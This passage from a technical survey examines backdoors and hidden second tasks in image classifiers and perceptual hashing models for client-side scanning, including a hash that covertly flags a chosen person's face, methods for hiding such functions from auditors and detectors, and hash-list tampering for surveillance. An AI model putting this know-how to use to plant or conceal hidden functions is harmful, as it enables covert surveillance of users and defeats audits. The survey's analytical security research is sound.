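Hijacking is a poor way to monitor a scanner's users, since the attacker has to disguise each picture before the model sees it.

### A second answer in the confidence score

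Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, hid a second answer in the classifier's apparent confidence, without altering any pictures. Their smile detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means "smiling", so scores of 0.95 and 0.75 give the same public answer. The supplier trains the network to give scores near 0 or 1 for women and closer to the middle for men, and can then read the person's sex from the score.

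The smile detector was 91.6% accurate on smiles, compared with 92.2% for an honest one, and its scores revealed the person's sex with 96.0% accuracy. A network trained only to recognise sex was 97.7% accurate. The honest detector's scores revealed sex with 68.2% accuracy, which Malekzadeh and colleagues attribute to the link between smiling and sex in the data.

The supplier needs to control the training and see the scores, but does not need to see the pictures, so keeping photographs on the phone and sending out only the score would offer no protection. Sending only the label, "smiling" or "not smiling", would remove the variation in confidence that carries the second answer.

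### Where the room comes from

Malekzadeh and colleagues give a simple example of why a second task needs spare capacity. Each data point has two unrelated yes-or-no properties, and a straight line can separate the points perfectly by either one. If a classifier can use only one line and its accuracy on one property is $a$, its accuracy on the other is $1.5 - a$, so perfect accuracy on one leaves the other at chance.

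A model that combines a public classifier with a secret one of the same size needs only twice the capacity of either. If each classifier outputs 0 or 1, the supplier can combine the answers into a single published score, 0.8 times the public answer plus 0.2 times the secret one. The possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and each corresponds to a different pair of answers, so the score reveals both.

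Large networks usually have far more capacity than their task requires. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, showed how this leaves room for a trigger. Consider a classifier that computes $w\cdot x$ for a picture $x$ and answers according to the sign. If ordinary pictures vary in only some of the possible directions, there is a pattern $\eta$ at right angles to all of them, so $\eta\cdot x = 0$. The weights $w$ can lie in the directions that ordinary pictures use. Adding a multiple of the pattern to the weights then changes nothing on ordinary pictures:

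$$(w + c\,\eta)\cdot x = w\cdot x.$$

With the trigger added, however, the result becomes

$$(w + c\,\eta)\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + c\,\lVert\eta\rVert^2,$$

and a large enough $c$ forces the attacker's answer.

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) defines the "memorization capacity" of a type of model as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs it can label in any combination while still giving the right answer on ordinary data. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor of the kind the paper studies can succeed, while a capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once. The theory covers forced labels in two-class problems, so it doesn't establish how much capacity a task like face recognition would need.

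When Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with ten keys, average accuracy fell by 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100, and the smaller ResNet-18 lost more. But a small network can still perform two modest tasks. The smile detector had only about 250,000 parameters, around a seventh as many as NeuralHash, so even a small scanner could secretly perform a second task.

A classifier's output can limit a hidden task before the network's capacity does. One label can't answer two unrelated questions about the same picture, so the face counter needs a pixel to indicate which question applies. Salem and colleagues can't directly hide a task with more classes than the public one. Their workaround, which spreads each answer over two queries, reduced accuracy on the hidden task to below 30%.

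Confidence scores can also hide only a limited amount of information. Malekzadeh and colleagues tried to hide five racial categories in the score of a classifier that sorts people into two age groups. They could recover race with 53.8% accuracy while keeping age accuracy at 81.9%. Putting more weight on race raised its accuracy to 71.5% but lowered age accuracy to 65.7%, which a customer would notice. A 96-bit perceptual hash can carry up to 96 bits of information about a picture, while one of five labels can carry at most 2.3.

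### Second tasks that nobody planted

Some networks can perform a second task without any tampering. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) used a publicly available classifier that detects sexual and violent pictures to sort faces by race. They did not change the model, but searched for a mask, a fixed pattern of changes to colour, brightness and shape, to apply to every face. With the right mask, the model tended to label faces from one group "normal" and those from the other "nsfw" (not safe for work).

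The program started with random masks, kept the ones that separated the groups best, and repeatedly combined and altered them. In three runs, the final masks sorted faces as black or white with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Sorting by age or sex reached only 64% to 66%. Skin tone directly affects a picture's brightness, so the masks may have separated the groups largely by brightness rather than by facial detail.

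Nobody built this behaviour into the model, although Cerreta and Costa call it a backdoor. Getting a content filter to sort faces therefore doesn't show that its supplier intended it to do so. The search took about ten million queries, which an online service could notice and limit. With a downloaded copy of the model, each search took about five hours on a single graphics card.

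## Triggers planted in hashing models for image search

A hashing model outputs a string of bits that a program compares with other strings, so an attacker has no label to force. Researchers have still planted triggers in hashing models, but nearly all of this work concerns models for image search, which learn something different from those in scanners.

### Same subject or same source

Someone who searches with a photograph of a dog usually wants to see other dogs. Developers therefore train hashing models for image search on pictures labelled by subject, so that pictures with the same label get similar hashes. Researchers call this semantic hashing. HashNet and CSQ are two common training methods, and CSQ packs the hashes of each category into an especially tight cluster.

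*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) arranges similarity in nested levels, from narrowest to broadest: exact duplicates, near-exact duplicates, edited copies of one source image, pictures of the same object, and pictures of the same category. Semantic hashing matches pictures of the same category, while copy detection goes no further than edited copies. If the query is a photo of a dog, a semantic search should rank photos of other dogs highly, but a copy detector should ignore them.

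An ideal copy detector keeps pictures from different sources far apart even when they show the same subject, according to Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. Their network, SSCD, learns this partly by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, and $j$ runs over pictures from other sources. The penalty grows sharply when two unrelated pictures get very close, so training spreads the embeddings out. Adding this term raised the network's copy-detection score from 33.0% to 50.4%. In a preliminary experiment, giving the term more weight made the embeddings better for finding copies and worse for classifying pictures by subject.

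A search also only has to rank pictures correctly, because it returns the nearest ones in the database however far away they are. A scanner has to decide whether a picture matches at all, and since most pictures match nothing, one threshold has to work for all of them.

### Measuring a search and an attack on it

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a search orders its results. Suppose a search returns $N$ pictures. Let $r_k$ be 1 if the $k$-th picture shows the right subject and 0 otherwise, let $P(k)$ be the share of the first $k$ pictures that show it, and let $R$ be the number of right pictures in the list. The average precision of that search is

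$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{N}P(k)\,r_k,$$

and mAP is the mean over all test searches. Targeted mAP (t-mAP) uses the same formula for pictures containing the trigger, but counts a result as right if it belongs to the attacker's chosen category.

Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a dog with a trigger to return boats, and the search returns a boat, a boat, a dog, a boat and a cat, in that order. The precision at the three boats is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the targeted average precision is 0.92. The ordinary average precision, which counts only the dog as correct, is 0.33.

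t-mAP measures how highly triggered searches rank pictures from the target category, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of those searches succeed. An attack that does nothing can also score well above zero. Ranking the database at random gives a t-mAP roughly equal to the share of its pictures that belong to the target category. That share is 1% for one of 100 equally sized classes, but more than half for people in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

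### Why crossing a boundary isn't enough

In a classifier, a trigger works once the target label scores slightly higher than the others. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *BadHash* that a trigger must do more to manipulate image search. Triggered images in a backdoored classifier tend to form a separate cluster, on the target's side of the decision boundary but away from the target's own images. Image search returns the images with the nearest hashes, so the trigger has to move an image's hash in among those of the target category. When Hu and colleagues tried Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack on a hashing model, with spiders as the target, the hashes of birds carrying the trigger stayed among those of other birds.

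As with classifiers, planting a trigger is harder if the attacker must keep the training labels correct. If the attacker can add triggered pictures labelled "boat", training pulls their hashes towards those of the boats, as it does with real boat pictures. *Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2021) reports a t-mAP of 99.8% for a simple attack of this kind, modelled on BadNets. Hu and colleagues got only 51.7% from their own version, perhaps because they used a different trigger and different test pictures. The higher result shows that a hashing model's lack of an output label need not be a serious obstacle.

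### CIBA: making the real subject harder to learn

The 2021 paper solves that problem with an attack that its later version calls CIBA ("confusing perturbations-induced backdoor attack"). In *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning*, Gao, Bai and colleagues assume the attacker can add a few correctly labelled pictures to the training data.

The attacker takes pictures from the target category, such as boats, and adds a small patch as the trigger. Like Turner and colleagues' attack on classifiers, CIBA makes the boats harder to recognise so that the network relies on the patch. It adds a faint perturbation that moves the boats' hashes away from one another and from where the category's hashes usually lie. The attacker needs only the patch, not the perturbation, to use the backdoor.

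With 40 poisoned pictures, the attack reached a t-mAP of 63% on ImageNet with 48-bit hashes. Some of that score comes from the patch itself, which is an adversarial pattern designed to move a picture's hash towards the target's, and even clean models show some t-mAP. Gao and colleagues also tested the attack on MS-COCO and Places365, a collection of scenes. They tried defending against it with pruning (removing parts of the network), differential privacy (adding noise to limit what training learns from any one picture), unlearning and human inspection. Correct labels and faint perturbations make the poisoned pictures harder for an inspector to spot, but the patch remains visible.

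### BadHash: a different invisible trigger for each picture

Hu and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't use a patch. The attacker can poison less than 1% of the training set and doesn't know the victim's network, though they may guess its general type.

BadHash uses an image generator to redraw each poisoned picture. One network turns the name of another category, which Hu and colleagues call the confusing label, into features and a typical hash for that category. The generator then redraws a picture from the target category so that its hash moves towards the typical hash while it still looks like the original. Another network is trained to tell redrawn pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator to make more natural changes. The poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, so the victim's model learns to treat the generator's faint changes as a sign of the target category.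 To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker runs any picture through the generator before submitting it.

On 100 ImageNet classes with 64-bit hashes, the average t-mAP was 88.9% for CSQ models and 86.2% for HashNet models. In a comparison on CSQ, BadHash scored 91.2% and the label-consistent attack scored 61.3%. Ordinary mAP was 84.6% with BadHash and 87.8% with the label-consistent attack, so BadHash did slightly more harm to normal searches.

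Results on MS-COCO varied much more, from 22% with computers as the target to 97.5% with cars. With people as the target, one model scored about 57%, hardly better than a shuffled database would.

Poisoned pictures made with one type of network usually worked on others too. Hu and colleagues measured how closely the poisoned pictures resembled the originals and found a structural similarity of 0.988 on ImageNet. They did not test any backdoor defences.

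### DarkHash: a backdoor without the training data

CIBA and BadHash both poison the data the victim trains on. In *DarkHash* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the attacker instead downloads a trained hashing model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again. This method suits models trained on private pictures, such as faces, which the attacker can't get.

The attacker collects 2,000 other pictures, adds a coloured square to a tenth of them and retrains only the last layers of the model. The training objective has three parts:

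- Pictures without the square must keep the hash features they had in the original model.
- Pictures with the square must move towards the average features of one category in the attacker's own collection.
- Neighbouring pictures with the square must move there together, so that the whole list of search results changes and not just the first one.

The attacker doesn't know which categories the victim's database contains. Zhou and colleagues found that triggered pictures still cluster together when the model searches an unfamiliar database. They submitted 100 triggered pictures and used the category that came back first as the target when calculating t-mAP. The score therefore measures whether triggered pictures land in the same category, but not whether the attacker can choose it.

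The average t-mAP was 80.2% across 120 combinations of database, network, training method and hash length. In 30 of these, both the victim's database and the attacker's collection came from ImageNet. Without those 30, the average was 77.9%. When the attacker's pictures came from CIFAR-10 instead, the average over another 120 combinations was about 70%.

The attack had some effect even when the attacker trained on images of random noise, with t-mAP between 43% and 61% on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs in 20 categories. More than a third of those photographs show people, so if the target category was "person", the lower scores are close to chance.

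Zhou and colleagues also compared their attack with earlier ones on the Pascal VOC dataset. In the earlier attacks, the attacker had the original training data. The table gives the results in per cent for a VGG19 network with 64-bit hashes.

| Attack | HashNet mAP | HashNet t-mAP | CSQ mAP | CSQ t-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | Not applicable | 60.9 | Not applicable |
| BadNets | 68.0 | 74.3 | 60.3 | 74.9 |
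| CIBA | 66.1 | 86.3 | 56.1 | 79.8 |
| BadHash | 61.8 | 86.6 | 60.3 | 80.6 |
| DarkHash | 70.1 | 88.5 | 61.1 | 83.7 |

DarkHash's lead over CIBA and BadHash is small, and the comparison may contain an error, because CIBA's scores on another network, ResNet50, are identical to two decimal places for HashNet and CSQ. DarkHash also did more damage in some other settings. For example, with 16-bit CSQ hashes on ImageNet, one model's mAP fell from 74.4% to 46.1%, which its users would surely notice.

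Retraining the backdoored models on clean data did not remove the backdoor. Pruning did, but it also made the search much less accurate. In a CSQ model, removing half the weights lowered the attack's success (t-mAP) from 89.1% to 72.6% and search accuracy (mAP) from 65.0% to 54.1%. Removing 70% of the weights lowered them to 8.8% and 29.0%.

Three detectors designed for classifiers also failed to expose the attack reliably. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find, because two of the detectors look for odd patterns in predicted labels, which hashing models don't produce. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has designed a defence for deep hashing specifically.

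### Attacks on other kinds of search

In *Invisible Black-Box Backdoor Attack against Deep Cross-Modal Hashing Retrieval*, Wang, Li and colleagues attack hashes used to search across different types of data, such as pictures and text.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, attacked image search without a trigger. They poisoned less than 1% of the training set so that searching with a chosen, unaltered picture would return pictures from a target category. They altered correctly labelled pictures from that category so that training on them would change the weights in nearly the same way as training on the chosen picture with a false label. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. It is meant to affect only pictures the attacker has selected in advance. Someone who controls a scanner's hash list could achieve the same thing far more easily by adding the picture's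 hash.

### Would a trigger work in a scanner?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a planted trigger in a hash trained for copy detection. Whether these attacks would work on such a hash probably depends on who the attacker is.

An attacker who can only contribute training pictures would struggle to plant a trigger in a copy detector. CIBA and BadHash rely on labels that mark which pictures belong together, but a copy detector learns from edited copies of each picture and has no categories. If an attacker put the same patch on a thousand different pictures, training would treat them as different and push them apart, which teaches the network to ignore the patch. SSCD's training also pastes random emoji and text onto pictures and rewards the network for recognising the pictures anyway.

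Training without labels doesn't by itself prevent backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) lists several places an attacker could interfere, including the step that decides which pictures form a matching pair. In models such as CLIP, outsiders can do this by writing captions, as Carlini and Terzis did. A copy detector trained only on pictures has no captions. The developer's own software creates the pairs, so an attacker would have to tamper with that software.

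A good copy detector also spreads pictures out instead of clustering them by category as semantic hashing does, so an attacker may have no region full of boats to aim for. Tight clusters seem to help the attacker. DarkHash's average t-mAP was 84% on CSQ models and 76% on the less clustered HashNet models. BadHash showed a similar gap when the attacker had to guess the type of network, but in its main ImageNet tests CSQ and HashNet came out about equal. Copy detectors don't separate pictures perfectly, though. SSCD sometimes treats different photographs of the same landmark as copies, and NeuralHash clusters faces together.

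A scanner is easier to attack in one respect, because a picture needs to match only one entry on the list, not a whole category. But the match has to fall within the scanner's threshold, which t-mAP doesn't measure. Suppose a triggered picture's 64-bit hash differs from every boat's by 15 to 18 bits and from all other hashes by more than 20. The search returns only boats and the t-mAP is 100%, but a scanner with a threshold of 8 bits finds no match.

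A dishonest supplier has much better prospects. DarkHash's training objective compares hash features, not labels, so in principle it could target one listed picture instead of a category average. BadEncoder did something similar with a single reference picture. Using a trigger to hide a listed picture should be easier still, just as evasion is easier than a forced collision. Both possibilities are only inferences until somebody measures how often they work and how many ordinary copies the altered hash misses.

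Jain and colleagues ran the closest experiment on a real copy detector. They started from the network that won the 2021 contest on Douze and colleagues' dataset, but gave it a hidden second task instead of a trigger.

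## A perceptual hash that also recognises a chosen face

Ofcom states in its overview that hashing is not suitable for recognising the same person in two pictures unless the pictures as a whole are very similar. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) quote and challenge this claim in *Perceptual hashing based client-side scanning*, a set of slides for an event at the French data protection authority. Their challenge is the hash that finds copies of listed pictures and also has a hidden second task, flagging new photographs of one chosen person.

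### What the attacker controls

The attacker is an organisation that supplies the hash for a client-side scanning system and sets its matching threshold, perhaps under a government mandate. It wants people's phones to report photographs of one person, the target. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker has photographs of the target and a few illegal images that are not yet on the hash list. It can also add a small number of entries to the list and see the pictures that the system flags. The researchers also assume that an organisation such as NCMEC can audit the images used to make the list, so the attacker can't add the target's photographs to it.

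They consider this attacker realistic because proposed laws would let public bodies provide the detection tools and host the list, and because somebody has to look at flagged pictures anyway. In Britain the mandate is still hypothetical. Imperial College London's 2023 press release on the study, *Tech mandated via Online Safety Bill ‘could turn phones into surveillance tools’*, said the bill was highly likely to let Ofcom require client-side scanning. Narayan's *Internet* (2026), a minister's written answer about encrypted messages and private cloud storage, states that the resulting Act does not require platforms to use client-side scanning.

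### Training one network for two jobs

Jain and colleagues started from a copy-detection network that turns a picture into an embedding of 256 numbers, scaled to length 1. In the main experiments, the embedding is the hash, and two pictures match if the Euclidean distance between their embeddings is below the threshold. The distance is 0 for identical embeddings and 2 for opposite ones.

They trained the network with a contrastive loss. Every training picture has a label, and the loss falls as pictures with the same label move closer together and pictures with different labels move apart. For a picture with embedding $E_i$, the loss is

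$$L_i=\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\lVert E_i-E_j\rVert+\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}\big(1-\lVert E_i-E_j\rVert\big).$$

$P_i$ contains the other pictures with the same label as picture $i$, and $N_i$ contains the pictures with different labels that are less than 1 away from it. Suppose an edited copy is 0.3 away from picture $i$ and two unrelated pictures are 0.8 and 1.3 away. The copy adds 0.3 to the loss, the nearer unrelated picture adds 0.2, and the other adds nothing because it is more than 1 away. The program compares each picture with the 22,500 most recent embeddings, so it finds plenty of unrelated pictures that are still too close.

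To train the model to detect copies, the researchers gave each of a million pictures a label shared only with edited versions of that picture. To train it to recognise the target's face, they added 100 photographs of the target and photographs of 1,000 other people. They gave all the target's photographs the same label and every other photograph its own, even when several showed the same person.

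| Pair of training pictures | Labels | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Two edited versions of one picture | Same | Closer together |
| Two different photographs of the target | Same | Closer together |
| Two different photographs of one other person | Different | Further apart |
| The target and another person | Different | Further apart |

If each of the 1,000 people had a single label, the loss would reward the network for recognising all of them, and it would probably become a general face recogniser, which an auditor could discover with photographs of almost anybody. Giving each photograph of a stranger its own label penalises the network for matching two photographs of the same stranger, so learning to recognise a face lowers the loss only if the face is the target's. The strangers' photographs also stop the network from treating every face as the target's.

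The complete training objective is

$$L=(1-w)\,L_{\text{primary}}+w\,L_{\text{secondary}},$$

where the primary loss covers copy detection and the secondary loss covers the face photographs. The researchers set $w$ to 0.03, and only about one in 360 of the pictures drawn during training showed the target. *Transpose Attack* (2023) gives a similar weighted sum as the general form of what it calls "hidden model attacks", in which a model learns an expected task and a secret one together.

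### Ten ordinary models and ten dual-purpose models

Jain and colleagues trained ten models for copy detection alone and ten dual-purpose models, each with a different target. The face photographs came from VGGFace2, a public collection of 3.3 million photographs of about 9,000 people. The researchers first removed wrongly labelled photographs and near-duplicates, which made up a fifth of the collection. If the near-duplicates had been left in, a model that could only detect copies might have appeared to recognise faces by matching two shots taken moments apart.

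They measured copy detection with micro-average precision (µAP). A program compares every test picture with every listed one and ranks all the pairs together, closest first. Then

$$\mu\mathrm{AP}=\sum_i p(i)\,\Delta r(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of the first $i$ pairs that are real copies and $\Delta r(i)$ is the increase in recall at pair $i$. Suppose there are four real copies to find. The closest pairs are a copy, a copy, a false match and a copy, and the fourth copy comes so far down that it adds almost nothing. Each copy raises recall by a quarter, so µAP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4, or about 69%. The mAP used for image search scores each search separately. Ranking all pairs together suits a scanner better because one threshold has to work for every picture.

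The table gives the median results. Each model's threshold is the one at which 90% of its copy matches were correct in a validation test.

| | Ordinary models | Dual-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-detection score (µAP) | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| Edited copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photographs of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| False positives per million photographs of other people | 5.7 | 82.7 |
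| False positives per million pictures, whole system | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The difference in copy detection is smaller than the usual variation between ordinary models. The ordinary models' 1.2% recall supports Ofcom's statement for a hash trained only to find copies, but the statement does not hold for every hash a supplier could build. The dual-purpose models flagged new photographs of the target more often than edited copies of listed pictures, although the two tests aren't equally hard.

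Recall on the second task varied widely between targets, with the middle half of the figures spanning about 18 percentage points. Jain and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they had two graphics cards per model and could not search thoroughly for the best training settings. A government could afford more hardware. It is harder to say whether its model would do better on phones, since ordinary people's pictures may be less suitable than photographs collected for face recognition.

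The models didn't become general face recognisers. When the researchers put photographs of someone other than the target on the list, the dual-purpose models flagged 0.5% of the other photographs of that person, compared with 1.1% for the ordinary models.

### Switching the function on

Training gives the target's photographs similar hashes, but the function stays off until the list contains an entry near them.

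The researchers first put the hashes of all 100 training photographs of the target on the list, then replaced them with fewer and fewer representative hashes. Performance barely fell even when they used only the average of all 100, which they call the template hash. A single hash is enough because training makes the hashes of the target's photographs cluster tightly.

The attacker can get the template hash onto an audited list by altering an illegal picture until it has that hash. Struppek and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of forced collision on NeuralHash. Jain and colleagues used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. The altered pictures had a median structural similarity of 0.98 to the originals. With one of them on the list, the scanner still flagged 67.2% of the target's new photographs.

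Testing the model with an honest list would therefore reveal no unusual matches, even with photographs of the target. An attacker can also watch a place by altering only the list, but with an honest hash they must add many entries to cover the different views.

### Bits, thresholds and more targets

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment under several other conditions. The table gives median results for the dual-purpose models. Changing the number of target photographs affects only the second task, face recognition, so they report only that task for those models.

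| Condition | Edited copies found | Target's photographs flagged | False positives per million photographs of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 49.3% | 67.2% | 82.7 |
| Embedding converted to 256 bits | 42.5% | 66.2% | 73.5 |
| Threshold for 95% correct copy matches | 44.0% | 66.8% | 76.1 |
| Threshold for 99% correct copy matches | 32.3% | 65.5% | 66.4 |
| 75 training photographs of the target | Not reported | 62.3% | 94.5 |
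| 50 training photographs | Not reported | 54.3% | 53.5 |
| 25 training photographs | Not reported | 34.7% | 65.3 |

Converting the embedding to bits with random hyperplanes, as NeuralHash does, made copy detection worse but hardly affected face recognition. After the conversion, some of the ordinary models gave many pictures the same hash, so the researchers excluded those models to keep the comparison fair. None of the dual-purpose models had this problem.

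A stricter threshold would be a poor defence here. Moving from the main threshold to the strictest one made the scanner miss about a third of the edited copies it had found, but lowered recall on the target by less than 2 points. Most of the target's photographs still match because they lie so close to the template.

The attack depends much more on having enough photographs. With 50, the model still flagged over half of the target's new pictures, but with 25 it flagged only about a third. Someone who is rarely photographed would be harder to target than a celebrity, although Jain and colleagues point out that better methods exist for learning a face from few photographs.

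They also trained one model to recognise all ten targets. Across the targets, the median recall was 51.3% and the median false positive rate was 97 per million photographs of other people. Copy detection was no worse, with a µAP of 59.7%. They attribute the weaker recognition to the network's limited capacity and their simple training method, and expect a larger network to handle more people.

### Independent evidence

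No one appears to have published an independent replication of the experiment. Later researchers have mostly cited it. Hawkes and colleagues, for example, mention the hidden face-recognition function as an established risk of client-side scanning without testing it again.

The closest independent result concerns networks that already recognise faces. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi and Nitzan (2023) planted backdoors that make such a network fail on people the attacker has chosen. They changed only the network's last weight matrix, without further training, and needed photographs of only the chosen people. When they hid ten celebrities one at a time, the network failed to match two photographs of the hidden person between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. In most cases, its accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.05 percentage points.

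This is the reverse of what Jain and colleagues did, since they trained a network that recognised no faces to recognise one. But it supports the general claim that an embedding network can respond differently to selected people in ordinary photographs, with no trigger and little change in its output for anyone else.

### Searching 4.5 billion pictures a day

Suppose the scanner checks 4.5 billion pictures, Jain and colleagues' daily figure, and the target appears in 100 of them. At the median recall, the scanner flags about 67 of these. At 82.7 false positives per million, it also flags about 370,000 pictures of other people who resemble the target. About one in 5,600 of the pictures the hidden function flags would show the target.

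The study reports a median precision of 48%, so about half of the flagged pictures showed the target. Precision depends on how common the target is. Based on the average number of photographs per person, about one test picture in 13,000 showed the target, compared with one in 45 million in this example.

The researchers measured the rate of 82.7 per million only on face photographs, and many shared pictures contain no face. They also tested the whole system on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, about 17% of which contain faces. In that test, adding the target's photographs to the list raised the median number of false positives by 0.3 per million, which would mean about 1,400 wrongly flagged pictures a day instead of 370,000. The faces in ImageNet are probably often small or in the background, while VGGFace2 photographs feature one person prominently. Real traffic includes many selfies and portraits,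 so the true number could be anywhere between 1,400 and 370,000 a day. The scanner may also miss more of the target's photographs when the face is small.

Even at the lower figure, pictures of other people would outnumber the target's by about 20 to 1, so the attacker needs a second filter. Hooda and colleagues point out that whoever receives the flagged pictures can run them through an ordinary face recogniser. If the recogniser wrongly accepted one stranger in 100,000, it would let through about four of 370,000 pictures of strangers. In practice more would get through, because strangers the hash wrongly matched are likely to look more like the target than most people do.

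The attacker also has to separate these pictures from the scanner's other mistakes, which is easy if the system records which list entry each picture matched. At the rate measured for the whole system, the scanner would wrongly flag about 12.5 million pictures a day.

Apple's threshold of 30 matches, designed to protect users, could also help filter out people other than the target. With 67% recall, a target would reach it after uploading about 45 suitable photographs. At the measured false-match rate, a stranger with 10,000 portraits would have fewer than one false match on average, although a close lookalike or a relative might have many more. But if Apple's second hash had no backdoor, the target's photographs would not match the altered illegal picture under that hash, so the attacker would have to control it as well or receive the pictures before the check.

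### How well hidden is it?

Jain and colleagues argue that an auditor with the model and the list of hashes would not suspect a second task, because the model neither flags every face nor recognises people in general, and its internal activity looks normal. To compare this activity, they averaged the outputs of one dual-purpose model's second-to-last layer over 1,000 ordinary pictures, then over 1,000 photographs of people who weren't the target. The two sets of averages looked alike when drawn as heat maps.

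This evidence is weak because it covers one layer of one model, and the researchers compared the maps by eye. They did not compare the model with an ordinary one, and an average can hide a few neurons that respond strongly to a small number of pictures. The target's own photographs produced a visibly different map, but the researchers argue that a realistic auditor wouldn't have those photographs.

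They state that they do not claim the function is undetectable, and they acknowledge that someone with photographs of the target could expose it. Imperial College London's press release went further, calling the software "indistinguishable from the original one". The experiments show only that the two kinds of model perform equally well at copy detection and produce similar numbers of false positives.

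The false-positive comparison also depends on the test system's accuracy. Dual-purpose models differed by hundreds of false positives per million, so even an extra 82.7 per million would not stand out. But Apple found only three false matches in 100 million photographs. If the hidden function added 0.3 per million to a scanner that accurate, it would produce about eleven times as many false positives, and the company might well notice.

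Training the dual-purpose models might leave a trace that an auditor could find without knowing the target. The training pushes photographs of the same stranger apart, and as a result these models confused strangers less often than ordinary models did. With outputs converted to bits, they wrongly matched 3 photographs per million to another non-target, compared with 29 for ordinary models. An auditor could measure this with any large collection of faces but would need ordinary models of the same design for comparison. A supplier could also explain the low figure as a deliberate privacy feature.

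Jain and colleagues did not try any published backdoor detector. DECREE, the method in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), would have been an obvious choice because it examines embeddings and needs no class labels. Its evaluation covered 444 encoders, 333 of them backdoored. DECREE searches for a small pattern that gives almost any picture the same embedding. In the version that Jin and colleagues reproduced, a model counts as backdoored if the pattern covers less than a tenth of the picture. The dual-purpose hash was not trained on such a pattern, so DECREE might well miss it, but its search might also find a patch resembling the target's face.

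The study also leaves out the checks that Zhou and colleagues ran on their backdoored search model: retraining on clean data, pruning, Neural Cleanse and SentiNet. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually small pattern can make a model output, but a hash has no labels. SentiNet covers up the parts of a picture that most influence the result. It would probably point to the face in a photograph of the target, but the auditor would need to have that photograph already.

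### Can a backdoor survive in a public model?

Hooda and colleagues object that security researchers can study a model installed on every phone, and that an update can destroy a function hidden in it. To keep the function, the attacker would also have to control future releases.

The experience with NeuralHash gives the first objection only limited support. Researchers extracted the model and found ways to force collisions, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Apple still hasn't disclosed what it now uses the hash for. Outsiders who have the model can test any picture they think of, but a second task built around one face responds to very few pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed more than 200,000 celebrity portraits, but this would probably expose such a function only if the collection included several photographs of the target.

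Even a suspicious result could be hard to interpret. NeuralHash gives some different-looking portraits identical hashes, and there is no evidence that anyone intended this. If an auditor found that one person's photographs clustered together, they would need to show that the photographs clustered far more tightly than other people's. The gap between 1% and 67% recall would be convincing, but a supplier could narrow it by accepting weaker recognition of the chosen face.

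Jain and colleagues think a second task would be harder to hide in a hand-designed hash such as PDQ, but not impossible. They suggest that an attacker could train a dual-purpose network and then reduce it to a simpler algorithm, for example by pruning, but they did not try this. A service that gave up deep hashes to avoid this risk would also find fewer edited copies.

The objection about updates is strongest when the service trains its own replacement. In the scenario that Jain and colleagues describe, however, the attacker supplies the hash and would presumably supply the next version too, with the function built in again. The altered picture on the list would normally have a different hash under the new model, so the attacker would need to add another picture or train the new model to give the target's photographs hashes close to the old picture's.

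Updates may also be rare, because changing a hash function requires recomputing every hash on the list from the original images. PhotoDNA has been in use for more than ten years. An attacker looking for one fugitive might need the hidden function for only a few weeks.

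## A hash list altered to watch a chosen place

An attacker can use a hash function that has no backdoor against its users by adding entries to the hash list. The simplest use is censorship. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on content moderation in encrypted services, describes how a scanner could suppress politically sensitive pictures once their hashes are on the list, and cites some evidence that actors in China may already do this.

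Photographs of a place are harder to detect than copies of a listed picture, because each visitor's photograph is a new image. Hooda and colleagues measured how many of these photographs a scanner would flag if an attacker added a limited number of well-chosen hashes to its list.

### Why a state might choose the list

The attacker in *Experimental Analyses of the Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (2024) is a government that wants to watch someone such as a journalist or a suspected whistleblower. The talk's slides list a hotel room and another country's embassy as possible targets. A hidden camera would capture more, but somebody has to carry it in, and whoever finds it may work out who put it there. With an altered list, visitors' phones become an "intermittent crowd-sourced camera". The attacker may not have to visit to get images of the place, since hotels and estate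 agents publish 3D tours.

The list is confidential, and anyone who obtained it would see only codes. Hawkes and colleagues recovered rough faces from such codes, but Madden and colleagues had little success recovering more varied pictures, so an inspector might not be able to recognise a hotel room from its code.

Entries also tend to stay on the list. According to the earlier version of the study, *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, there was no way to request a deletion. A new hash function would disrupt this attack, as it would a backdoored model, but a government that can order the curator to add hashes could order new ones.

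### Covering a scene with a few hashes

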